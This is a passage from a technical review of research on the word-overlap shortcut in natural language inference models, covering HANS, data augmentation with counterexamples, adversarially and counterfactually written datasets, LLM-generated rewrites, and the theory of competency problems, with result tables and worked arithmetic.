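In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) made counterexamples from ordinary MNLI sentences instead of templates. They used the grammatical parses supplied with MNLI to find hypotheses with a subject, a verb and an object. They skipped telephone conversations, sentences with a pronoun as subject or object, and the verbs "be" and "have". A program then swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Each original sentence and its swapped version formed a new pair labeled "neutral".

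Some swapped sentences made little sense, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and some labels were doubtful, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. The researchers kept these pairs. They added sets of 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to MNLI, the largest of which made up about 0.3% of the training data. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set and compared the results with 100 runs on MNLI alone, so the large gains are unlikely to have come from chance differences between runs.

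On HANS pairs with a swapped subject and object, BERT's average accuracy rose from 19% to 53% with 101 pairs added to its training data and to 100% with 405. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The next table gives the results for each heuristic with 405 added pairs. The last column averages the entailed and non-entailed halves.

| Part of HANS | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
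| Lexical overlap | 28% → 71% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 74% |
| Subsequence | 5% → 25% | 99% → 84% | 52% → 55% |
| Constituent | 13% → 23% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 60% |

The gain on lexical overlap pairs is partly real, because accuracy rose much more on non-entailed pairs than it fell on entailed ones. For subsequences, the two changes nearly cancel out, so BERT had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment". Still, with 405 added pairs, BERT's accuracy on one type of non-entailed subsequence, such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", rose from 2% to 47%. But it also rejected more valid inferences with a similar structure. Its accuracy on pairs like "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors" fell from 99% to 70%.

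One likely reason for the losses is that none of the swapped pairs had the label "entailment", so BERT could reduce its errors on them by predicting entailment less often whenever all the words match. Another training set supports this explanation. It combined swapped pairs with pairs that put a sentence into the passive, some of which were entailed. With 405 pairs from this set, BERT got 64% of the non-entailed and 92% of the entailed lexical overlap pairs right, an average of 78%. Min and colleagues conclude that swapping alone is more effective, but that is true only for the non-entailed pairs.

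### Two explanations for the effect of so few examples

Min and colleagues test two explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT already extracts the relevant grammar but doesn't use it, because MNLI has few examples that show why grammar matters for inference. If so, a small number of counterexamples should be enough to correct the failures, and training on one construction should help with others. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT's vectors lack some of the grammatical information it needs. BERT would then have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

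Most of the results for lexical overlap support the first explanation. Adding 1,215 pairs that contained only simple swaps also raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases from 41% to 89%, and on those with relative clauses from 33% to 83%. As a control, the researchers added pairs in which they had scrambled the words of both sentences and assigned labels at random. This did not improve on MNLI alone, so adding unusual data was not enough by itself to raise accuracy.

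Passives fit the second explanation better. With 1,215 swapped pairs, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%, while its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 67%. The average of the two therefore fell from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 40%. The researchers suggest that BERT may not have learned a strong representation of passives in pretraining. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which BERT reached 100% on passives after training on about 2,000 of them, although it may have memorised those templates.

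BERT could also have learned a cruder rule from the swapped pairs, namely to answer "non-entailment" when two nouns change places. This rule gives the wrong answer for both kinds of passive pair. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", even though the nouns change places. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", where the nouns stay in the same order. But BERT must have learned more than this rule, because its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", in which the remaining nouns keep their order.

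### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a general method for finding out why a model fails a challenge set. They take a model trained on the original data, train it further on a small number of challenge examples, and then test it on new examples from both the original dataset and the challenge set. The method has three possible outcomes, and all three occurred when they applied it to sections of the Stress Test.

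| Score on the original test | Score on the challenge set | Likely explanation | Stress Test sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has difficulty learning the skill | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Falls | May rise or not | The two datasets conflict, for instance in their labels or accidental cues | Numerical reasoning |

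For the word overlap section, 100 examples were enough for ESIM, an older neural network, to close more than 90% of the gap between its two scores. Those 100 examples equal less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that ESIM did poorly on the section because its training data was missing something easy to add, not because the model has a basic weakness.

A model could do well on that section by learning to ignore the added phrase "and true is true", so this result does not show that ESIM had stopped using word overlap. The researchers found a similar problem with the numerical reasoning section, where ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, probably without learning arithmetic. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are labeled "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind can exceed 80% accuracy.

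Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested whether training on template-made counterexamples carries over to natural sentences. They studied word overlap and a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a word like "not". Their detailed figures are for the second shortcut, but they report similar results for overlap. The model learned to handle the templates' artificial phrases but still relied on the shortcut in ordinary text. With 500 added examples in the style of the Stress Test, its accuracy on the Stress Test pairs where the shortcut fails rose from 38.7% to 65.8%, but its accuracy on the equivalent pairs in a balanced set of ordinary MNLI sentences stayed at 45.7%. With 50,000 added examples, the two scores were 68.4% and 47.1%.

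Repeating natural counterexamples from MNLI worked only slightly better. Accuracy on the difficult balanced pairs reached 49.0% with 20,000 added copies and 47.9% with 50,000, compared with about 71% on the whole balanced set. Zhou and Bansal conclude that this kind of data alone cannot fully remove the shortcuts. Their model was an older type that encodes each sentence separately, so BERT might learn more from the same data.

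The third outcome also occurs with larger models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to RoBERTa-large on a task whose premises are tables of facts. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved the model's accuracy on similar examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

### Removing the natural counterexamples

Tu and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, removing counterexamples that MNLI already contains. They sorted its non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest. Scores on HANS fell steadily. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did about as well as guessing, no better than models without pretraining. Many of the removed pairs had only partial overlap, since just 727 non-entailed pairs have full overlap. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change scores on HANS.

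Pretraining therefore helped these models learn to reject misleading overlap from a few examples in the fine-tuning data, but it was not enough by itself. Removing those examples also lowered the performance of the largest model, RoBERTa-large, though slightly less than that of the others.

The models also need more training to learn from these examples. BERT's accuracy levelled off after about five passes through the data on MNLI as a whole, but took about ten on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% word overlap.

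This complicates the case for adding counterexamples, because the experiment with swapped sentences used only three passes. The next table compares that experiment's results with those of Tu and colleagues, who trained BERT on MNLI alone for 20 passes and kept the version with the best MNLI development score. Each figure is an average over the entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
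|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, three passes | 62% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| MNLI and 405 swapped pairs, three passes | 74% | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| MNLI, up to 20 passes | 75.8% | 52.7% | 59.1% | 62.5% |

Longer training on MNLI's own counterexamples improved BERT about as much as adding 405 new ones, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different software. The improvements were also spread similarly across the three heuristics, with most of the gain on lexical overlap. All of the swapped pairs and 85% of the 727 natural counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type, so this is the pattern one would expect if models mainly learn the kinds of counterexample they see.

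Tu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained BERT on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase datasets, including PAWS. BERT's HANS score rose from 62.5% to 68.2%. Accuracy on lexical overlap pairs rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, but accuracy on subsequences barely changed, from 52.7% to 53.1%. Leaving out PAWS, which has many misleading word matches, lowered the overall score by 3.6 points. Leaving out the ordinary Quora question pairs lowered it by 5.0 points, so the benefit didn't come mainly from extra counterexamples. RoBERTa-base, which already scored 74.1%, did not improve with the additional datasets.

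### Equalising the labels at every level of overlap

If models learn the shortcut because overlap predicts entailment, removing that correlation should stop them from learning it. Delbari and Pilehvar tested this in 2025. They divided MNLI's training pairs into 100 groups by word overlap. In each group, they discarded pairs with the more common labels until all three labels were equally frequent. This reduced the training set from 392,000 pairs to 235,000. They then fine-tuned BERT five times on the full set and five times on the balanced one.

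| Test | Full MNLI | Balanced MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| HANS, entailment half | 97.7% | 79.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment half | 32.4% | 48.8% |
| HANS, overall | 65.0% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose by 16.4 points, but accuracy on the entailment half fell by 18.6. A shift in BERT's threshold for predicting entailment would produce this pattern, and these results give no evidence that it learned a better rule. The loss on MNLI may come from having 40% less training data.

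Delbari and Pilehvar argue that if the overlap shortcut were the main cause of BERT's failures on HANS, balancing the data should have raised the total score. This doesn't necessarily follow, because balancing removes a reason to answer "entailment" when all the words match but adds no examples that show how to use word order instead. It may also leave very few pairs to learn from. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap. On that count, at most 363 pairs can have the rarer of the two non-entailed labels, so a set balanced across all three labels would contain at most about 1,090 pairs with full overlap.

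Their argument has some force, though. In the balanced data, only a third of the pairs with full overlap were entailed, but BERT still predicted entailment for about 65% of HANS, compared with 83% after training on all of MNLI. Something other than the exact proportion of matching words must have led to those predictions. BERT may have relied on similarity of meaning. The researchers balanced the labels only by exact word matches, so a hypothesis that replaced a word with a synonym would have counted as having lower overlap. BERT could still have learned to associate very similar sentences with entailment, and the sentences in each HANS pair are very similar.

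### Removing the pairs that support the shortcut

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, removed all MNLI training pairs that combined high word overlap with the label "entailment". They also removed the contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. After ordinary training on the remaining pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 58.9% on MNLI and from 62.4% to 54.3% on HANS.

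This removal may have replaced one shortcut with its opposite. In the remaining data, a pair with high overlap was never entailed, so training would have rewarded BERT for answering "non-entailment" whenever most of the words matched. That rule would score 50% on HANS, close to the actual result, and would produce many errors on ordinary entailed pairs in MNLI. The researchers don't report separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS, so the overall score can't confirm this explanation. They also removed two kinds of pair at once, and the missing contradictions probably account for some of the drop on MNLI.

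The remaining data still contained useful information about word order. Korakakis and colleagues trained a second BERT model on it with their method, InterpoLL, which uses a small extra model to divide the training examples into those it labels correctly, which tend to fit the shortcuts, and those it gets wrong. InterpoLL then mixes the encoder's vector for each example in the first group with the vector for an example in the second group that has the same label, giving the second vector a weight of up to one half. The resulting model scored 65.3% on MNLI and 71.9% on HANS. Its HANS score was 17.6 points higher than that of a model trained the ordinary way on the same examples.

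## Training experiments with counterexamples written by people or language models

People and language models can write more varied examples than templates can, but most of the data they have written targets a model's mistakes in general or phrases in the hypothesis that give away the label. Few of the pairs have high word overlap without entailment. Only some of the studies that train on this data report results on HANS, ranging from no visible effect to a gain of 11 points.

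### Writing pairs that fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI*, researchers gave crowd workers a short passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong. After each attempt, the worker saw how much probability the model gave to each label. The worker kept trying until the model made a mistake or the worker reached the limit, which was five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each pair that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

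The researchers ran three rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In the first, workers tried to write pairs that fooled a large version of BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second, they tried to fool RoBERTa models that had also trained on the first round's pairs and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For the third, the researchers added the second round's pairs to the training data and took passages from news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia.

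One passage from the second round explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled the pair "entailment", although the passage contradicts the hypothesis. Nearly all of the hypothesis's content words occur in the passage, so this pair is close to a counterexample to the overlap shortcut. But workers could use any weakness they found. In a sample of 500 pairs from each round, 38% of pairs in the first round and 32% in the second involved reasoning about numbers.

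Most of the roughly 163,000 training pairs did not fool the model, because the researchers kept the failed attempts for training and the models labeled more than 80% of all the collected pairs correctly. The test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on these test sets.

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
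|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 90.6% |
| The same plus Adversarial NLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| The same plus Adversarial NLI, hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

These gains do not come from having more data. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the new pairs and kept the training set the same size. Accuracy on the three development sets rose from 48.0%, 24.8% and 31.1% to 73.3%, 42.4% and 40.5%, while accuracy on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed.

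The last row of the table makes the gains in the second and third rounds harder to interpret, because a model given only the hypotheses came within three points of one that was also given the passages. The researchers attribute this small gap to the test sets being too hard for the full model to do better. The gap also means that most of RoBERTa's gains there could have come from cues in the hypotheses.

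The main results do not include HANS, so the closest test is the word overlap section of the Stress Test. RoBERTa scored 67.9% on it without the new pairs and 67.4% with them, despite the additional training data. On the numerical reasoning section, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% with the new pairs. As with swapped sentences, the model improved on the kinds of examples that the added data contained.

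### Minimal edits that flip the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to edit existing examples so that the correct label changed, with as few changes to the text as possible. For each SNLI pair, workers edited the premise to fit each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the hypothesis, which produced five pairs including the original. Three of the five have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a model can't predict their labels from the hypothesis alone.

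In one example, the hypothesis is "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket." In the original premise, a girl in yellow shorts and a white jacket has a tennis ball "in her left pocket", so the label is "entailment". A worker deleted those four words. The new premise, "The girl in yellow shorts and white jacket has a tennis ball", doesn't specify where the ball is, so the label becomes "neutral".

This edit breaks the link between the hypothesis and the label, but it supports the overlap shortcut. The original premise contains eight of the hypothesis's nine words and the edited one contains six, so overlap fell when the label changed. A counterexample to the shortcut would have to keep the words and change their relation. For instance, a premise in which the girl has a tennis ball in her hand and a key in her pocket contains eight of the nine words but doesn't entail the hypothesis.

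The finished training set has about 8,300 pairs, of which 6,664 are edits. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on it and on ordinary SNLI samples of several sizes.

| BERT's training data | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same 1,700 pairs and their edits (8,300 in total) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
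| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training data held at 8,300 pairs, the edits raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 points on edited hypotheses, but lowered it by about 4 points on ordinary pairs. The larger gain came on the test where hypothesis cues are useless, as one would expect from training on families of pairs that share a hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues did not test on HANS, and their edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs.

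### Comparison with the same amount of ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the benefit extends to unedited data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They did each training run 20 times with different settings and tested the models on MNLI, whose sentences come from other genres.

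Models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most sections of the Stress Test showed the same pattern. On the negation section, which adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the models trained on edits did worse than both other groups. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an association between negation and contradiction already present in the originals.

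They also tested on HANS-type examples, but reported only that accuracy was "consistently below 3%". This figure presumably refers to the non-entailed pairs, since a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS overall. More than 6,000 hand-edited pairs were therefore not enough to teach RoBERTa to reject misleading overlap, though with scores this low we can't tell whether the edits helped slightly. In the 2020 experiment with swapped subjects and objects, 405 pairs had been enough for one type of sentence, but that model had also trained on all of MNLI.

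The results may be weak partly because edited pairs repeat much of each other's text. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary samples of the same size. If editing a pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edited pairs for testing models, and think expert guidance might help workers target particular shortcuts.

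### How an edit can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an example as a vector x made up of robust features x_r, which determine the correct label, and spurious features x_s, which only correlate with it. The label y is +1 or −1. The robust features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_r, which is μ_r when y is +1 and −μ_r when y is −1.

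An edit moves the robust features by yz_r and the spurious ones by yz_s, and reverses the label. After the edit, the robust features have mean y(μ_r + z_r). For the edited example to look typical of its new label, that mean should equal −yμ_r, which gives z_r = −2μ_r. An ideal edit doesn't change the spurious features, so z_s = 0. The same spurious value then occurs once with each label and no longer predicts the label.

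But this also happens to any robust feature that the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose there are three features, equally predictive and equally noisy. The first records whether the premise supports the hypothesis's details, the second whether the sentences agree on who did what to whom, and the third, which is the shortcut, whether their words match. The table shows a typical entailed example and three ways of editing it.

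| Example | Details | Roles | Word overlap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | entailment |
| Edit to both robust features | −1 | −1 | +1 | non-entailment |
| Edit to the details only | −1 | +1 | +1 | non-entailment |
| Edit to the details that also lowers overlap | −1 | +1 | −1 | non-entailment |

If workers make the first kind of edit to every example, including the reverse edit to non-entailed ones, overlap stops predicting the label and a linear classifier gives overlap no weight. With the second kind, the classifier gives no weight to overlap or roles, though it needs roles for the example with the lawyer and the actor. The third kind is worse because it removes the weight on roles and leaves the weight on overlap unchanged, so overlap's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half.

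The tennis ball edit is of this third kind. Many others may be too, because Kaushik and colleagues don't list reordering words among the common types of edit. Workers mostly replaced people or objects, added or removed details, and changed numbers or negations. Joshi and He likewise argue that edits can prevent a model from learning robust features that were left unchanged, and can worsen existing spurious correlations. The linear model leaves out a lot about how BERT learns, but it fits the negation result and the very low scores on HANS.

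### Data written partly or wholly by language models

For *WANLI* (2022), GPT-3 wrote new pairs modelled on difficult ones from MNLI, and crowd workers revised and labelled them. The dataset has about 108,000 pairs, and MNLI is almost four times as large. RoBERTa-large still scored 11 points higher on HANS after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, so more data can't explain the gain. But the datasets differ in many ways besides their counterexamples, and the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

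In 2022, Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate new versions of SNLI and MNLI. They filtered the output with z-statistics, which measure how far a feature's labels depart from an even split, given how often the feature occurs. They reported that models trained on the new versions did better on other datasets than models trained on the originals. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that researchers must name the suspect features in advance. This is easy for word overlap, which is already known, but the method leaves unknown shortcuts in place.

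Writing examples to fool a model did not produce data free of shortcuts, and neither did combining GPT-3 with human editors. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) grouped examples that a fine-tuned model represented with similar vectors. They called an example a minority example if its label differed from the most common label in its group. They trained RoBERTa-large without any of the minority examples they had identified and tested it on minority examples from the test set. As a control, they trained it on a random subset of the same size.

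| Dataset | Random subset | Minority examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| WANLI | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 44.2% | 12.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than 30 points on the two newer datasets, compared with 21 on MNLI, even though the newer datasets were meant to contain fewer shortcuts. Their majority examples evidently contain patterns that a model will follow if no training examples contradict them. These patterns do not necessarily involve word overlap, because the examples were grouped using a model's vectors rather than a named feature.

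### Machine-written edits in 2025

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated the editing of premises. He first looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that predict a label, scoring each one by

log(number of times the phrase occurs with the label) × log(P(label | phrase) / P(label)).

The phrase "nobody is" ranked first for contradiction, with a score of 8.26. All 1,784 of its occurrences have that label. GPT-5-mini then edited premises to change the label without changing the hypothesis. Two language models checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only the edits both accepted.

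The model was ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, and it had already been trained on SNLI. Each pass of further training used 58,524 sentence pairs: 14,631 originals containing the suspect phrases, their 14,631 edited versions, and 29,262 ordinary pairs newly sampled for each pass. The main measure was consistency, the share of originals for which the model labeled both the original and its edited version correctly.

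| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Originals, edits and ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain in consistency. However, the experiment had no control model that received the same amount of further training on ordinary data alone. The 936 test pairs also came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so some of the gain could reflect the model learning how GPT-5-mini edits captions.

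Román Jaimes did not test on HANS, and his method may make the overlap shortcut worse. His instructions to the editing model required a premise written for "entailment" to explicitly confirm the hypothesis's details, and a simple way to do that is to repeat the hypothesis's words. In one example, the model inserted "tall" before "man" in a premise about a man in front of a class, so that the hypothesis "A tall human standing" would follow from it. The edit raised the number of hypothesis words that appear in the premise from two of four to three, while the label changed to "entailment".

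### Rewriting without changing the label

Another approach is to change the wording of a pair but keep its label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, applied this to MNLI. The language model Qwen2.5-7B rewrote pairs from a pool of 50,000 under 12 instructions, such as increasing or decreasing word overlap, adding or removing negation, and making the hypothesis longer. Alavi kept a rewrite only if a separate NLI model gave the original label a probability of at least one half and the text passed a check for naturalness.

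The rewrites followed the instructions, and those meant to increase word overlap raised it by 0.32 on average. But at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had both full overlap and a non-entailment label, like the examples in the difficult half of HANS. The checking method may be partly responsible, because it would have rejected any counterexample that the checking model misclassified. Rewrites that lower the overlap of entailed pairs also contradict the shortcut, but HANS can't show their effect because all its hypotheses use only words from their premises.

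Alavi continued training three models on these rewrites after their ordinary training on about 390,000 MNLI pairs. The table shows averages over three runs of each model. The figures for the entailment half can be calculated from the other two, since the halves are the same size.

| Model and further training | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 98.0% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
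| BERT, 4,000 steps | 98.7% | 20.1% | 59.4% |
| BERT, 12,000 steps | 97.7% | 31.7% | 64.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, none | 99.8% | 54.8% | 77.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 12,000 steps | 99.8% | 58.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, none | 99.0% | 36.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3,000 steps | 98.7% | 38.7% | 68.7% |

BERT's accuracy on the entailment half barely fell after 12,000 steps, so its gain reflects more than a change of threshold. The gain is still small, because BERT continued to get more than two thirds of the non-entailed pairs wrong, and its accuracy in the weakest of the six HANS categories rose only from 5.8% to 9.5%. Without any added data, model-based debiasing with features designed for HANS raised accuracy on the non-entailment half further, to 58.5%, although accuracy on the entailment half fell to about 81%.

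Even the small gain may come from longer training rather than from the rewrites. Longer training on MNLI alone had improved HANS scores in earlier experiments, and no model received 12,000 further steps on ordinary MNLI pairs for comparison. The lack of any real gain after 4,000 steps also fits this explanation. But if as many as 2.1% of the rewrites were full-overlap, non-entailed pairs, that would be about ten times their share in MNLI, so these few counterexamples could have helped. Testing a set of rewrites with many such pairs would show how much their scarcity limited the gain, but Alavi did not do this.

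Choosing the rewrites automatically did not help either. One method used a language model to describe how pairs that BERT got wrong differed from pairs it got right confidently. The descriptions covered style and complexity but never word overlap. BERT trained on the rewrites this method suggested scored 62.8% on HANS, less than with all 12 instructions used equally. Alavi's explanation is that neither the language model's descriptions nor counts of words in single sentences captured the relation between premise and hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava did rediscover word overlap in MNLI when they had a language model write each suspected pattern as a short program that could compare the two sentences.

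The rewriting model, Qwen2.5-7B, was much better at rejecting misleading overlap than the models trained on its output. Prompted without fine-tuning, it got 88.9% of the non-entailment half of HANS right and about 75% of the entailment half. It could usually recognise non-entailment pairs with full overlap, so it might have written more of them if the instructions had asked for that combination.

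## Theory and planted-shortcut experiments: what a model learns in place of the shortcut

A model that stops following the overlap shortcut on counterexamples may have learned to compare who did what to whom, or it may have found another feature that happens to separate the counterexamples from the rest of the training data. It is hard to tell which on MNLI because nobody has a full list of its shortcuts. Simple arithmetic shows how a new shortcut could replace the old one, and several teams have tested for this by planting their own shortcuts.

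### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 2,250 pairs in which all the words match, of which 2,000 are entailed and 250 are not. These figures are close to McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI (2,158 and 261). A classifier whose only input is whether the words match must give all 2,250 pairs the same probability of entailment, P. Training chooses the P that minimises

−2,000 × ln P − 250 × ln(1 − P)

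This is smallest when P = 2,000/2,250, or about 0.89. The log-odds of entailment, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then ln 8, or about 2.08. The classifier answers "entailment" every time and gets the 250 natural counterexamples wrong.

Adding 1,750 counterexamples makes the two labels equally common. The log-odds fall to ln 1 = 0, so overlap no longer helps the classifier predict the label.

Suppose the added counterexamples come from templates and share a marker that the original pairs lack, such as a small vocabulary that includes "lawyer" and "actor". A classifier that can detect both the word overlap and the marker can treat the counterexamples separately from the original pairs.

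| Pairs with full overlap | Entailed | Not entailed | Log-odds of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, no marker | 2,000 | 250 | 2.08 |
| Added pairs, with marker | 0 | 1,750 | increasingly negative as training continues |

This classifier has learned to answer "entailment" if the words match, unless the marker is present. This exception rule fits all the added data, and its only errors are the same 250 pairs as before. It also reduces the total training loss from 2,773 to about 785, so training pushes the model strongly toward it. On ordinary sentences, which lack the marker, the log-odds are still 2.08, the same as without the counterexamples. But on new pairs from the same templates, the classifier would correctly answer "non-entailment".

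A model that compared who did what to whom would also get the remaining 250 pairs right, but only those pairs favour this solution over the exception rule, since both fit the 1,750 added pairs. Once a model has learned the exception rule, more counterexamples with the same marker do little to change it.

Adding entailed pairs from the same templates, as McCoy and colleagues did, helps because the marker no longer predicts the label, so the model needs another feature to tell the marked pairs apart. It could still use that feature only when the marker is present and follow the shortcut everywhere else. Zhou and Bansal's results seem to fit this pattern, since their model improved on the templates' artificial phrases but not on a balanced set of ordinary sentences.

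There is also evidence against the exception rule. Min and colleagues made counterexamples from ordinary MNLI sentences, and BERT improved greatly on HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects after training on them. HANS has a different vocabulary, so the improvement can't have depended on particular words in the counterexamples.

The exception rule is an example of a more general effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can tie a behaviour to a marker more strongly when its training data also contain similar examples with neither the marker nor the behaviour.

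### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard for datasets without simple shortcuts. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that language understanding tasks should meet this standard because meaning depends on how words combine, and no single word settles whether one sentence follows from another. If "cat", "sleeping" or even "not" strongly predicts the label, the correlation comes from how people wrote the data.

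To detect such correlations, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times a feature occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. p₀ is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with SNLI's three. In the worked example, adding counterexamples lowers overlap's z for entailment from 36.9 to 0.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, using a strict threshold to correct for the number of tests. Many more words exceeded it than earlier analyses would suggest. Those analyses mostly focused on words that strongly predict a label, whereas this test also detects common words that are weakly associated with one, such as "for" and "to", which occur disproportionately often in neutral pairs.

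Models seem to learn these weaker correlations too. The researchers tested ALBERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, on inputs containing only one word. Its average probability for "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

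Word overlap fits this framework less well than single words do, because it is a relation between two sentences. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. Overlap can also be relevant to the correct answer, as Joshi, Pan and He argued. Requiring it to be uninformative is therefore a choice about how to build a dataset and doesn't follow from what entailment means. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews. A program for sorting reviews can reasonably use that fact, but a test of language understanding should control for it.

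A bigger limitation is that the test covers one feature at a time. In the worked example, overlap passes with a z of 0 even though the exception rule leaves the shortcut intact on ordinary sentences. Among pairs without the marker, overlap still has a z of 36.9. The marker has a z of 41.8 for non-entailment, but the test would detect it only if someone thought to include it.

The theory also explains why collecting more data in the usual way doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues model a writer's habits as a filter on unbiased data. When a feature occurs with the label the writer finds less natural, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws another. The favoured label's share among examples with the feature is 1/(2 − r). To produce the eight-to-one ratio in the worked example, writers would have to discard seven out of eight non-entailed pairs with full overlap. The favoured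 label's share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect.

They prove that a feature in edited examples loses its correlation with the label under any of three conditions: the original data were unbiased, the editors change the feature every time, or the label changes in half of the edited examples that contain the feature. Only the last is practical, so they advise editors to change the label about half the time. Their data fit this advice. In edits to a set of yes/no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the single-word correlations disappeared. In edits to film reviews, where the label always changed, the correlations looked about the same as before.

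The proof assumes that edits to different features are independent, which Gardner and colleagues call unrealistic for text written by people. The proof also covers only the edited examples. If editors always change the label and never change the overlap, the 2,000 entailed and 250 non-entailed pairs become 250 entailed and 2,000 non-entailed ones. Adding these to the originals gives 2,250 pairs with each label, which is why the ideal edit in Joshi and He's analysis always changes the label.

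### Unlearning the shortcut without learning the task

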